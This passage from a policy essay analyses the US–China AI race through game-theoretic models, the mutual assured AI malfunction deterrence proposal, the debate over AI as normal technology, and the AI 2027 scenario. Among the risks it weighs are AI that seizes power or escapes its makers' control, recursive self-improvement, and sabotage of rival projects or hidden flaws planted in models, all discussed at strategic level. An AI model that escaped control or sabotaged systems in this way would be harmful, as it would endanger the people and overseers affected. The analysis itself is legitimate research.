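| Add the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
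| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The dangers include AI that seizes power, people who use obedient AI to seize it, preventive war, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Technical research that makes AI obedient would remove only some of these. Racing also leaves less time for that research. If AI develops twice as fast, scientists have half as long to study the systems at each level before more capable ones replace them. Racing makes safety tests much less useful too, because a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little by learning that its system is dangerous.

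In these tables, the danger doesn't change the game. It lowers P from 2 to 1, which is still above S, and racing remains the best reply whatever the other side does. The game changes only when the prize shrinks and the value of cooperation rises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum seem to understate their own argument here, because a lone racer runs many of the same risks. If the danger had also lowered T from 4 to 2, the second table would already have been an assurance game.

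Their last step raises R because countries that cooperate can share safety research and are less likely to fight. Young (2025) formally models this kind of benefit in *Who's Driving?*, where shared safety work becomes more valuable as more developers join. Cooperation is stable in his model if those benefits are large enough, audits are affordable and the other developers can credibly punish cheats. He only sketches the proof.

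Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on the case where a rival is certain to race, since they consider it unrealistic. They argue that nobody is bound to race, and that a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to join in. They wrote in July 2025 that there was no true race to AGI yet, pointing to low government investment, openly released models, and researchers who still moved between countries and leading companies.

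### A path through three games

Roussel and colleagues' model goes further than the RAND model because a large enough danger can make restraint the best choice even against a racing rival. It has four possible "worlds". In Preemption the only stable outcome is a race, in Trust the states are in an assurance game, and in Safe Harmony each state pauses whatever the other does. Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, requires one state to be ahead, so evenly matched states can face only the first three.

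The model uses a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, a figure chosen in light of surveys of AI researchers in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster. With a technological uncertainty of 0.1 and a full winner's advantage (W = 1), equal rivals are in an assurance game when the catastrophe cost C is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

When W is only 0.3, any loss from catastrophe (C) above zero makes the game at least an assurance game. Once C reaches about 2, restraint becomes a player's best choice whatever others do.

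For equal rivals, both thresholds depend on a single ratio:

(1 + C)/W

The ratio is how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe win, divided by how much worse a safe second place is than a safe win. It is the reciprocal of Armstrong and colleagues' enmity measure. When the ratio is below about 2.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.6 and 9.9 it is an assurance game, and above 9.9 it is a harmony game.

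Now suppose AI grows more capable, and the prize grows before the danger does:

| W | C | Ratio | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

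At the start, the winner's advantage and the danger are both small, and the states are in an assurance game, where both can hold back if they trust each other. Then the winner's advantage more than triples. The harm from a catastrophe has grown fivefold, but the ratio has halved, and the states are in a dilemma. As the danger keeps growing, they return to an assurance game and finally reach harmony.

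The two assurance games in the table are equally hard to solve, because in each a state needs to be about 48% confident that its rival will pause. But failure does more harm in the third row, where a mutual race leaves each state 0.53 worse off than mutual restraint, compared with 0.16 in the first row.

The states would avoid the dilemma if AI became frightening before it became decisive. If C rose to 3 while W was still 0.3, the ratio would be above 13 and both states would pause. If W then rose to 1, they would be back in an assurance game, and at no point would either have had a reason to race while the other held back.

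On this path, the danger always outweighs the prize eventually, because the model caps the prize but not the cost of catastrophe. W can't exceed 1, however badly a state would suffer under a dominant rival. But some governments may see defeat as no better than extinction, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. For them the ratio is 1, however terrible extinction is, so according to the formula they should race.

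Katzke and Futerman avoid this result because they take restraint to mean that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody has to live under a rival that has it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still develops the technology, but with full safety, and when both states pause, each has an even chance of losing. A government that fears a rival's victory would have a better reason to stop under a treaty that kept anyone from winning.

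The danger of a race can also grow because a catastrophe becomes more likely. In the model, a state that accepts more risk also gains more speed, so the two thresholds move in opposite directions (W is 1 throughout):

| Risk from racing | Assurance game begins at C of | Harmony begins at C of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

When states race more recklessly, mutual restraint therefore becomes possible sooner. But each state also becomes more reluctant to hold back alone, since a reckless rival is harder to beat.

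### Do leaders see the danger?

The case depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite public statements, opinion polls and government action. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about AI risks at a British summit, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. In October 2025, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

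Most of these signals are weak evidence, because signing a letter or answering a poll requires no sacrifice. The polls also asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend. The government measures did require some sacrifice, but they covered testing and information-sharing and didn't make anyone slow down. Most of the evidence is Western, and it doesn't show how big a prize leaders think AI is, which is the other half of the ratio. If leaders have come to see AI as both more dangerous and a bigger prize, they may be no closer to restraint than before. The hacking incidents of 2026 are a stronger test, since companies and governments had to decide how to respond.

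Leaders of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. Amodei, who has spoken of "immense and grave risks" on a World Economic Forum podcast, said an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but won't do it alone. The same is true of players in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would keep to a pause once it knew the others were doing so, and the men's remarks don't show whether their companies would. If they would, inspections might be enough. If they wouldn't, the agreement would also need penalties.

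Some political leaders seem much less worried. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also remove the fear that is supposed to produce restraint.

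Even responsible leaders may disagree about what is safe, and the less worried side then largely determines the result. In the third row of the path, W is 1 and both states put the catastrophe cost at 3. If one of them puts it at 1 instead, that state will race whatever its rival does. The other would have held back if its rival had, but it now expects a race and so races too. If the worried state puts the cost at 10, it will pause alone, but its rival will win about 82% of the time and the chance of catastrophe will fall only from 15% to about 12%.

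Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers, and they say restraint will require common knowledge of the risk. Washington has to know that Beijing is worried and that Beijing knows Washington is worried too, and the same has to be true for Beijing.

Even if both sides reach an assurance game, they can still end up racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that rational governments have no reason to break an agreement that serves them both, and that trust will build as each sees the other comply. But governments that have just come through a prisoner's dilemma will have seen each other race, so they may start with little trust. In the third row of the path, two governments that each think the other is 40% likely to stop will both carry on, although each would prefer that both stop.

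Confidence might be easier to build if the race hasn't really started. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point to Washington's looser export controls on chips, which would be a strange policy in a race for survival. They think most of the talk of a race comes from the American side, and that China may start racing if it comes to believe that talk.

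## The case that rivals will threaten and sabotage each other near decisive capability

A government that sees a rival about to pull permanently ahead can race, accept defeat, or try to stop the rival's project, first with threats and then with hackers, saboteurs or missiles. Katzke and Futerman count such an attack among the dangers of a race. Other analysts think the prospect of one could slow the race.

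The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to wreck its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a country threatens to attack before its rival finishes, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. Tan explains that retaliation wouldn't work here because a rival can no longer threaten a second strike once the leader has an obedient AGI.

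### Why a shift in power can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that such a deal can still fail if power is about to shift far and fast, because the side growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour it later.

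Suppose a leader and a laggard have benefits worth 20 a year to divide for ten years, or 200 in total. Each year they can bargain or go to war. The winner of a war gets everything that remains, and each side loses 20 by fighting. Today each side has a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth 80 to each (half of 200, minus 20). An even split would give each side 100.

Now suppose the leader's AI will cut the laggard's chance of winning to 10% next year. War would then be worth −2 to the laggard (10% of 180, minus 20), so the leader could keep everything from then on. Before the shift, the leader can hand over at most this year's 20. The laggard gets 80 by fighting now and at most 20 by waiting, so it fights. The leader could offer an even split for all ten years, which both would prefer to war, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word.

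If the laggard loses its strength slowly enough, peace is possible:

| Year | Benefits remaining | Laggard's chance of winning a war | Value of war to the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 80 |
| 2 | 180 | 44% | 60 |
| 3 | 160 | 38% | 40 |
| 4 | 140 | 29% | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 17% | 0 |

The value of war to the laggard falls by 20 a year, and the leader can offset this by giving it all of each year's benefits. After four years the laggard has received 80, as much as it could have expected from war, and the leader keeps the remaining 120. If the laggard's chance of winning had dropped from 50% to 17% in a single year, it would have fought. Any first-year drop to below about 44% leads to war.

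A leading country might try to commit itself to restraint before it becomes dominant. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The systems would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. He doubts Washington would constrain itself that much. He also notes that a dominant United States might leave China alone anyway, because a confrontation would use up resources and could still put American cities at risk.

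Nuclear weapons might protect the laggard even without a promise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at the first attempt, with no realistic way to test its plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its control systems off any network. In the example, the laggard would have no reason to fight if its weapons guaranteed it at least 60 of the 180 that remain after the first year.

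### Why the threat becomes credible late

While a rival's AI is only slightly better, a country that attacks it risks war to avoid a small loss. As the rival nears decisive capability, doing nothing may become worse than attacking. Once the rival has that capability, it can defeat an attack. A threat to attack is therefore most credible just before the rival becomes dominant.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think this period would begin with recursive self-improvement through fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. A country that reached this stage could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, and loss of control would also threaten its allies.

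The threat works only if rivals see what is happening in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a further assumption, that stopping a project once outsiders can detect it would prevent the development of more capable AI. Delaney thinks China might miss its chance if AI improved too fast, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. He expects China to have time to notice if the change takes months to years.

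The project also has to be vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's projects are, because their data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race. Attackers could start by quietly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles if the project continued.

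Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to hold both sides back because both have the same weaknesses. If China attacked American data centres while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments rarely rush into inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. They don't expect the standoff to be permanent, but they hope it will last some years, until countries can replace it with something easier to verify.

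### Whether the leader would back down

A credible threat can still fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may have little to lose by carrying on until someone attacks.

The earlier example shows how serious this objection is. If the leader holds back, it gets an even split worth 100. If it races and nobody attacks, it gets 180, even after handing over the first year's benefits. If the laggard can stop the project with a cyberattack that costs each side 10 and restores the even split, an attack leaves each side with 90. The laggard would otherwise get 20, so its threat to attack is credible. But the leader's 90 after an attack is only 10 less than it would get by holding back, so it will race unless it thinks an attack is at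 least 89% likely.

A more destructive attack would deter the leader more, but the laggard would be less willing to carry it out. If the attack costs each side c, the leader holds back once it thinks the chance of an attack is at least

80/(80 + c).

The laggard prefers attacking to waiting only when c is less than 80. Even at that limit, the leader holds back only if it thinks an attack is at least 50% likely. With these numbers, no threat the laggard would carry out can deter a leader who thinks an attack is less likely than not.

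Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to continue. Rivals can show their resolve with small attacks, and the country has to spend money on defences instead of research. If rivals respond most harshly to fully autonomous research, the country also has a reason to choose a less risky method. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a project down, but it somewhat weakens the claim that the threat alone would be enough.

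Delaney divides the forecast into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American projects and delay them by at least six months. If it attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplies these to get about 25%, which he describes as the chance that such a conflict slows AI by at least six months. But the first two steps already include that delay, so by his own definitions its chance is at least 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

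The last step is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Delaney thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. But China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. They might also refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, although they could say they were slowing down for safety reasons of their own.

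### Root's five games

Root is less hopeful that sabotage will remain only a threat. In his opening prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China choose between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to depend on what the rival does, which isn't possible in a game played once with simultaneous choices.

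Root then adds three complications in turn, and each makes the contest less stable. In an invented example of how this can happen, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1.

The first complication is "wonder weapons", new arms made possible by AGI that upset the military balance. If a country sabotages a cooperative rival and gets these weapons first, they raise its payoff from 4 to 8 and lower its rival's from 1 to −3. Mutual sabotage was already the equilibrium and remains so, but the gain from betraying a cooperative rival rises from 1 to 5, so an agreement would need much heavier penalties to hold.

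Root next adds repeated play, which often helps cooperation because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. With the original payoffs, a country that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation can last if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. With wonder weapons, the immediate gain rises to 5 and the required chance to 83%. If the weapons also leave the victim unable to punish anyone, repetition doesn't help. This may partly explain why repeated play makes matters worse in Root's analysis.

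The option of a preemptive strike then gives each country a reason to act on suspicion. Suppose a first strike is worth 1 to the country that launches it. A country that waits gets 3 if its rival also waits, but −3 if the rival gets the weapons first. Striking is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of getting the weapons first. The rival can make the same calculation, so each has reason to fear that the other is about to strike.

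Only the final addition points towards cooperation. Root lets existential risks build up from misuse, AI that doesn't do what its makers want, and the spread of dangerous systems. He finds that these risks could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the example, betrayal stops being attractive once it raises each country's expected loss from a catastrophe by more than 5. The game is then an assurance game, in which cooperation is an equilibrium but mutual sabotage remains one too.

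A danger affects the countries' decision to cooperate only if they can still avoid it. If dangerous models have already spread and can't be recalled, both countries face that risk whether or not they cooperate, so it cancels out of their decision, as the catastrophe cost did in Tan's model. A long period of sabotage could therefore make the world much more dangerous without making cooperation more attractive.

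Root adds the complications in an order that suits the analysis, which may not be the order in which they occur. If new weapons arrive before governments take the shared danger seriously, the most unstable period will come first.

### Red lines, hidden computers and gradual progress

Critics of MAIM doubt that anyone would know when to attack. Delaney notes that a country can approach superintelligence by adding a little more computing power each month, whereas a nuclear strike is a single unmistakable event. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might mistakenly start a war over ambiguous evidence.

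Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have said they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. Delaney makes a similar point about NATO, which hasn't said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member country shot it down. A state could also use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it is getting close to the line.

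These comparisons have a weakness, because autonomous AI research is harder to see than a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. It takes place inside a company, where it may look much like ordinary research. David Abecassis of MIRI has also warned that the final stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that with good monitoring governments could agree on an earlier line. But they wrote in September 2025. By late 2026, as Conitzer notes, companies had already started to pursue recursive self-improvement, which leaves less room for an earlier line.

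The computers may also be hard to attack. Mazarr argues that without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. A country could make attacks even harder by training its AI underground or across many sites. Delaney replies that the computing power is still concentrated in few places and that moving it would take time, which China could use to catch up. China could also plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States unwilling to trust those models with military tasks.

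Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. One reason, given in *Against racing to AGI*, is that if projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

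Mazarr recommends the opposite. He attributes the nuclear peace to neither side being able to get away with a first strike, so he wants AI projects that can survive an attack and formal promises not to launch one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

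Powell's logic suggests that the timing of such protection matters a great deal. Defences built early, while neither side fears imminent defeat, could remove the temptation to attack. If a leader starts building them when its rival is already afraid, the rival will see that it can stop the project this year but not next year, and the construction could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

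Mazarr's other objection is that progress will be too gradual for anyone to start a war over it. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single step would make a country dominant. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

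The table of slow decline partly supports Mazarr. Gradual change gives the leader time to compensate the laggard, but in that example the leader must give up all the benefits for four years to keep the peace. If it offered less, it would face a war no matter how gradual the change was.

A slow approach also gives governments more time to misjudge each other. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody is sure what rivals can do, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Such a race would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, and Powell expects bargaining to fail when power shifts suddenly.

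Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns that a government could attack because it expected a rival to become able to disarm it in a first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Mazarr finds little sign of this fear so far. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts don't think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model.

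## The case that no decisive moment comes

Several American scholars expect AI to change economies and armies over decades, as electricity did, a view Mazarr also attributes to Chinese experts. On this view, no country will suddenly and permanently lose. If they are right, the United States and China will go on trading, regulating and arming alongside each other for the foreseeable future.

### From a better model to more power

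In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to major inventions such as electricity and the internet, and argue that such technologies pass through several stages before they change much. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and organisations then decide whether to use the products and slowly rearrange their work around them. This last stage, diffusion, takes decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that diffusion will be slow even if models keep improving fast. Their view therefore doesn't lose support when a laboratory makes a breakthrough or gain it when a model disappoints.

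In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) notes that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. Engineers also have to work out what customers need and take responsibility for what they ship, and AI hasn't sped up those parts. New medicines face a harder limit, because clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said AI would often have to learn the awkward cases by doing real work inside organisations, which limits its speed. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra challenged this by asking what would happen if AI became better at applying lessons from fields where data is plentiful to fields where it is scarce. If it did, much of that slow learning would be unnecessary.

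Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view to the US–China contest in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The atomic bomb was a milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They also doubt that anyone could keep it secret, since hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI, mostly in private companies. They argue that what matters is which country puts AI to better use.

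This argument relies on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding examined past industrial revolutions and was less interested in who invented new technology than in why some states were better than others at adopting it on a large scale. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy.

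But Ding's cases are about economic power, whereas Aschenbrenner and the supporters of MAIM worry about weapons. A state with an AI that could disable a rival's missiles or power grid wouldn't need to retrain its workforce before using it. Armies can also be slow to adopt new technology. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), complain that American security agencies don't get the newest models early, buy slowly and resist new ways of working. Still, a frightened government could probably fix its purchasing rules much faster than an economy can reorganise.

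### Several races at once

Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, and Mitre count five AI races between the United States and China. The countries compete to invent the best models, use AI in their armed forces, use it in their economies, and supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and software. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should avoid. The United States has a narrow lead in the first race and a weaker position in the others. China, for example, installs more industrial robots than any other country.

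Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026). He thinks the most likely result is "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheap models and in AI for factories and machines. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, describes a Chinese strategy that fits this forecast, in which Beijing still invests in better models but also promotes cheap ones that anyone can download, hoping the world will adopt them. African developers choose models for practical reasons such as cost and access, according to Munga (2026) in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*.

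These writers disagree about which country is better at diffusion. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that Ding thinks China is much worse at it than people usually assume. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the United States the edge in 2025 because of its cloud computing and workforce training. But if neither country leads in everything, each has something the other would miss, which can help cooperation.

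### What repetition does to a dilemma

If no decisive moment comes, the two countries play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each can respond next year to what the other does this year. Suppose both are holding back, and each threatens to race forever if the other races even once. A country that races then gets T that year and P every year after, instead of R every year.

Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Impatience lowers it, and so does any chance that the game will end. Keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore stable when

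δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. A government that discounts next year's payoffs by 5% and sees a 10% chance each year that the game will end has a δ of about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.9), well above that.

The threshold depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals copy every advance so quickly that the payoff from racing alone is 3.2 instead of 4, the threshold falls to about 0.17. A larger payoff from racing alone raises it, as Root's wonder weapons did.

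Having several contests at once can also help sustain cooperation. Suppose a country that cheats on an AI agreement gains 3 now and loses 1 in every later round. It will keep the agreement only if its δ is at least 0.75. If cheating on a trade deal instead means gaining 1 now and losing 3 in every later round, a δ of 0.25 is enough to keep that deal. If a breach of either deal ends both, a country that cheats on one might as well cheat on both, gaining 4 now and losing 4 in every later round. The threshold for the package is 0.5, so a government with a δ of 0.6 would keep the AI agreement as part of the package but break it if it stood alone. But a quarrel over trade could then end restraint on AI.

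The two governments do keep meeting. President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington in September 2026, and in November Liu and Widder (2026) wrote in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the two presidents were about to meet again in Shenzhen, where they would probably continue their talks on AI. But repetition makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. And if restraint depends on the threat of permanent retaliation, a single false alarm would end cooperation for good.

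Cooperation also collapses if both sides know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, both race in the tenth because neither can retaliate afterward. Both can foresee this, so restraint in the ninth round earns them nothing in the tenth, and they race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the first. Each player ends up with 20 points, when ten rounds of mutual restraint would have given it 30.

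Cooperation can unravel even without a fixed end date. Suppose both countries expect that from the sixth round on, each round will have only a 40% chance of being followed by another, because someone may reach decisive capability. Since 40% is below the threshold for cooperation, both will race from the sixth round on. Expecting this, both will also race in the fifth round, and so on back to the first.

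The argument over whether AI will bring a decisive moment is also an argument over whether restraint can last today. If leaders expect such a moment, they will act as if a last round is coming, and that is enough to undermine restraint even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it isn't. The exception is if growing danger has turned the last round into an assurance game. Both sides can then hold back in it, and cooperation in the earlier rounds needn't unravel.

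### How long leads last

The American lead in models seems to have shrunk. *AGI is not a milestone* put it at 6 to 12 months at most in May 2025. That November, in Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Kahl estimated it at about six months and said that not long before, he would have put it at one or two years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, even though Washington was tightening its chip controls for much of that time. Falling costs also help the followers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year.

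However, these comparisons mostly cover models the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. In October 2026 OpenAI posted one such model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A follower that matches the best released model may therefore still be well behind the leaders.

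The American lead in computing power is also much larger than the lead in models. *The Myth of the AI Race* estimates that the United States has roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and China around 10%. Kahl thinks this probably puts China years behind in computing power. Computing power would matter even more if progress came to depend on how many AI researchers a company could run at once.

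The Asia Society also points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. But four years is longer than the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive.

### What 2026 has shown

Where researchers have measured adoption, it has often been slow. According to the 2025 guide, almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures are old for AI, but Narayanan offered newer evidence in July 2026. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes getting the same task right every time and avoiding irreversible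 mistakes.

Other events fit the gradual view less well. In the same talk, Narayanan said AI seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries. Three months later, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's work on hundreds of mathematics problems. He could answer that he expects AI to do best where a computer can check the result, as it can with a proof, and that a theorem doesn't change the balance of power. Even so, his claim about insight looks weaker than it did in July.

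AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It credited AI assistance with 80% of the speed-up.

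Some economists are worried too. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Görgen, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, 2026). According to CMS's summary, *'We Must Act Now'* (2026), it warned that the coming change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and far faster. The statement is opinion rather than data, but less than a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had placed their own expectations for AI's effect on jobs towards the aggressive end of economists' views.

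### Telling a gradual path from an abrupt one

Slow adoption so far can't settle the matter, because both sides expect it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that gradual early effects don't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid change, but Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) says that it too predicts continuous progress, with a sharp acceleration around the time that AI automates AI research.

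Toner advises anyone who predicts a decisive change to name the milestone that will trigger it, and gives fully automated AI research as one example. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan noted in September 2026 that the highest level on Anthropic's own scale of research automation was still at 0%. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that somebody can specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to define. He also thinks human control could break down in a closed loop with no people in it, and that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power.

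The speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with both views. If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the last (six months, then three, then six weeks), all ten years' worth arrives within a year. A second and a third speed-up, each larger than people could have achieved with the previous generation of AI, would therefore point to an abrupt path. If AI takes over nearly all research tasks and the pace levels off, Narayanan's bottleneck is real.

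Faster research would be decisive only if it produced power outside the laboratory. One sign would be a new model that gave its owner a large military or economic advantage within months, without years of adoption. Another would be the leader's advantage over its followers growing from three months to six, and then to twelve. Rivals might miss the early signs if the leading company kept its best models to itself.

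## What published scenarios assume about the game at each stage

Scenario writers describe events from one month to the next, so they have to decide what turns a race into a deal or a war. An analyst who describes a single game can leave open how the players got into it and how they might get out.

### A leader that sees no reason to stop

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, from mid-2025 to 2030. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, its lead author.

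At first only American companies race. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. China's leader distrusts software companies and gives AI little support, but in mid-2026 he starts merging Chinese AI research into one national effort around DeepCent, which is about six months behind. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

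In AI 2027, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold by August 2027. DeepCent, the Chinese company, is two months behind and likely to fall further back, so China is interested in an arms control treaty, but the United States prefers to extend its lead. Later, in one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" after China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause.

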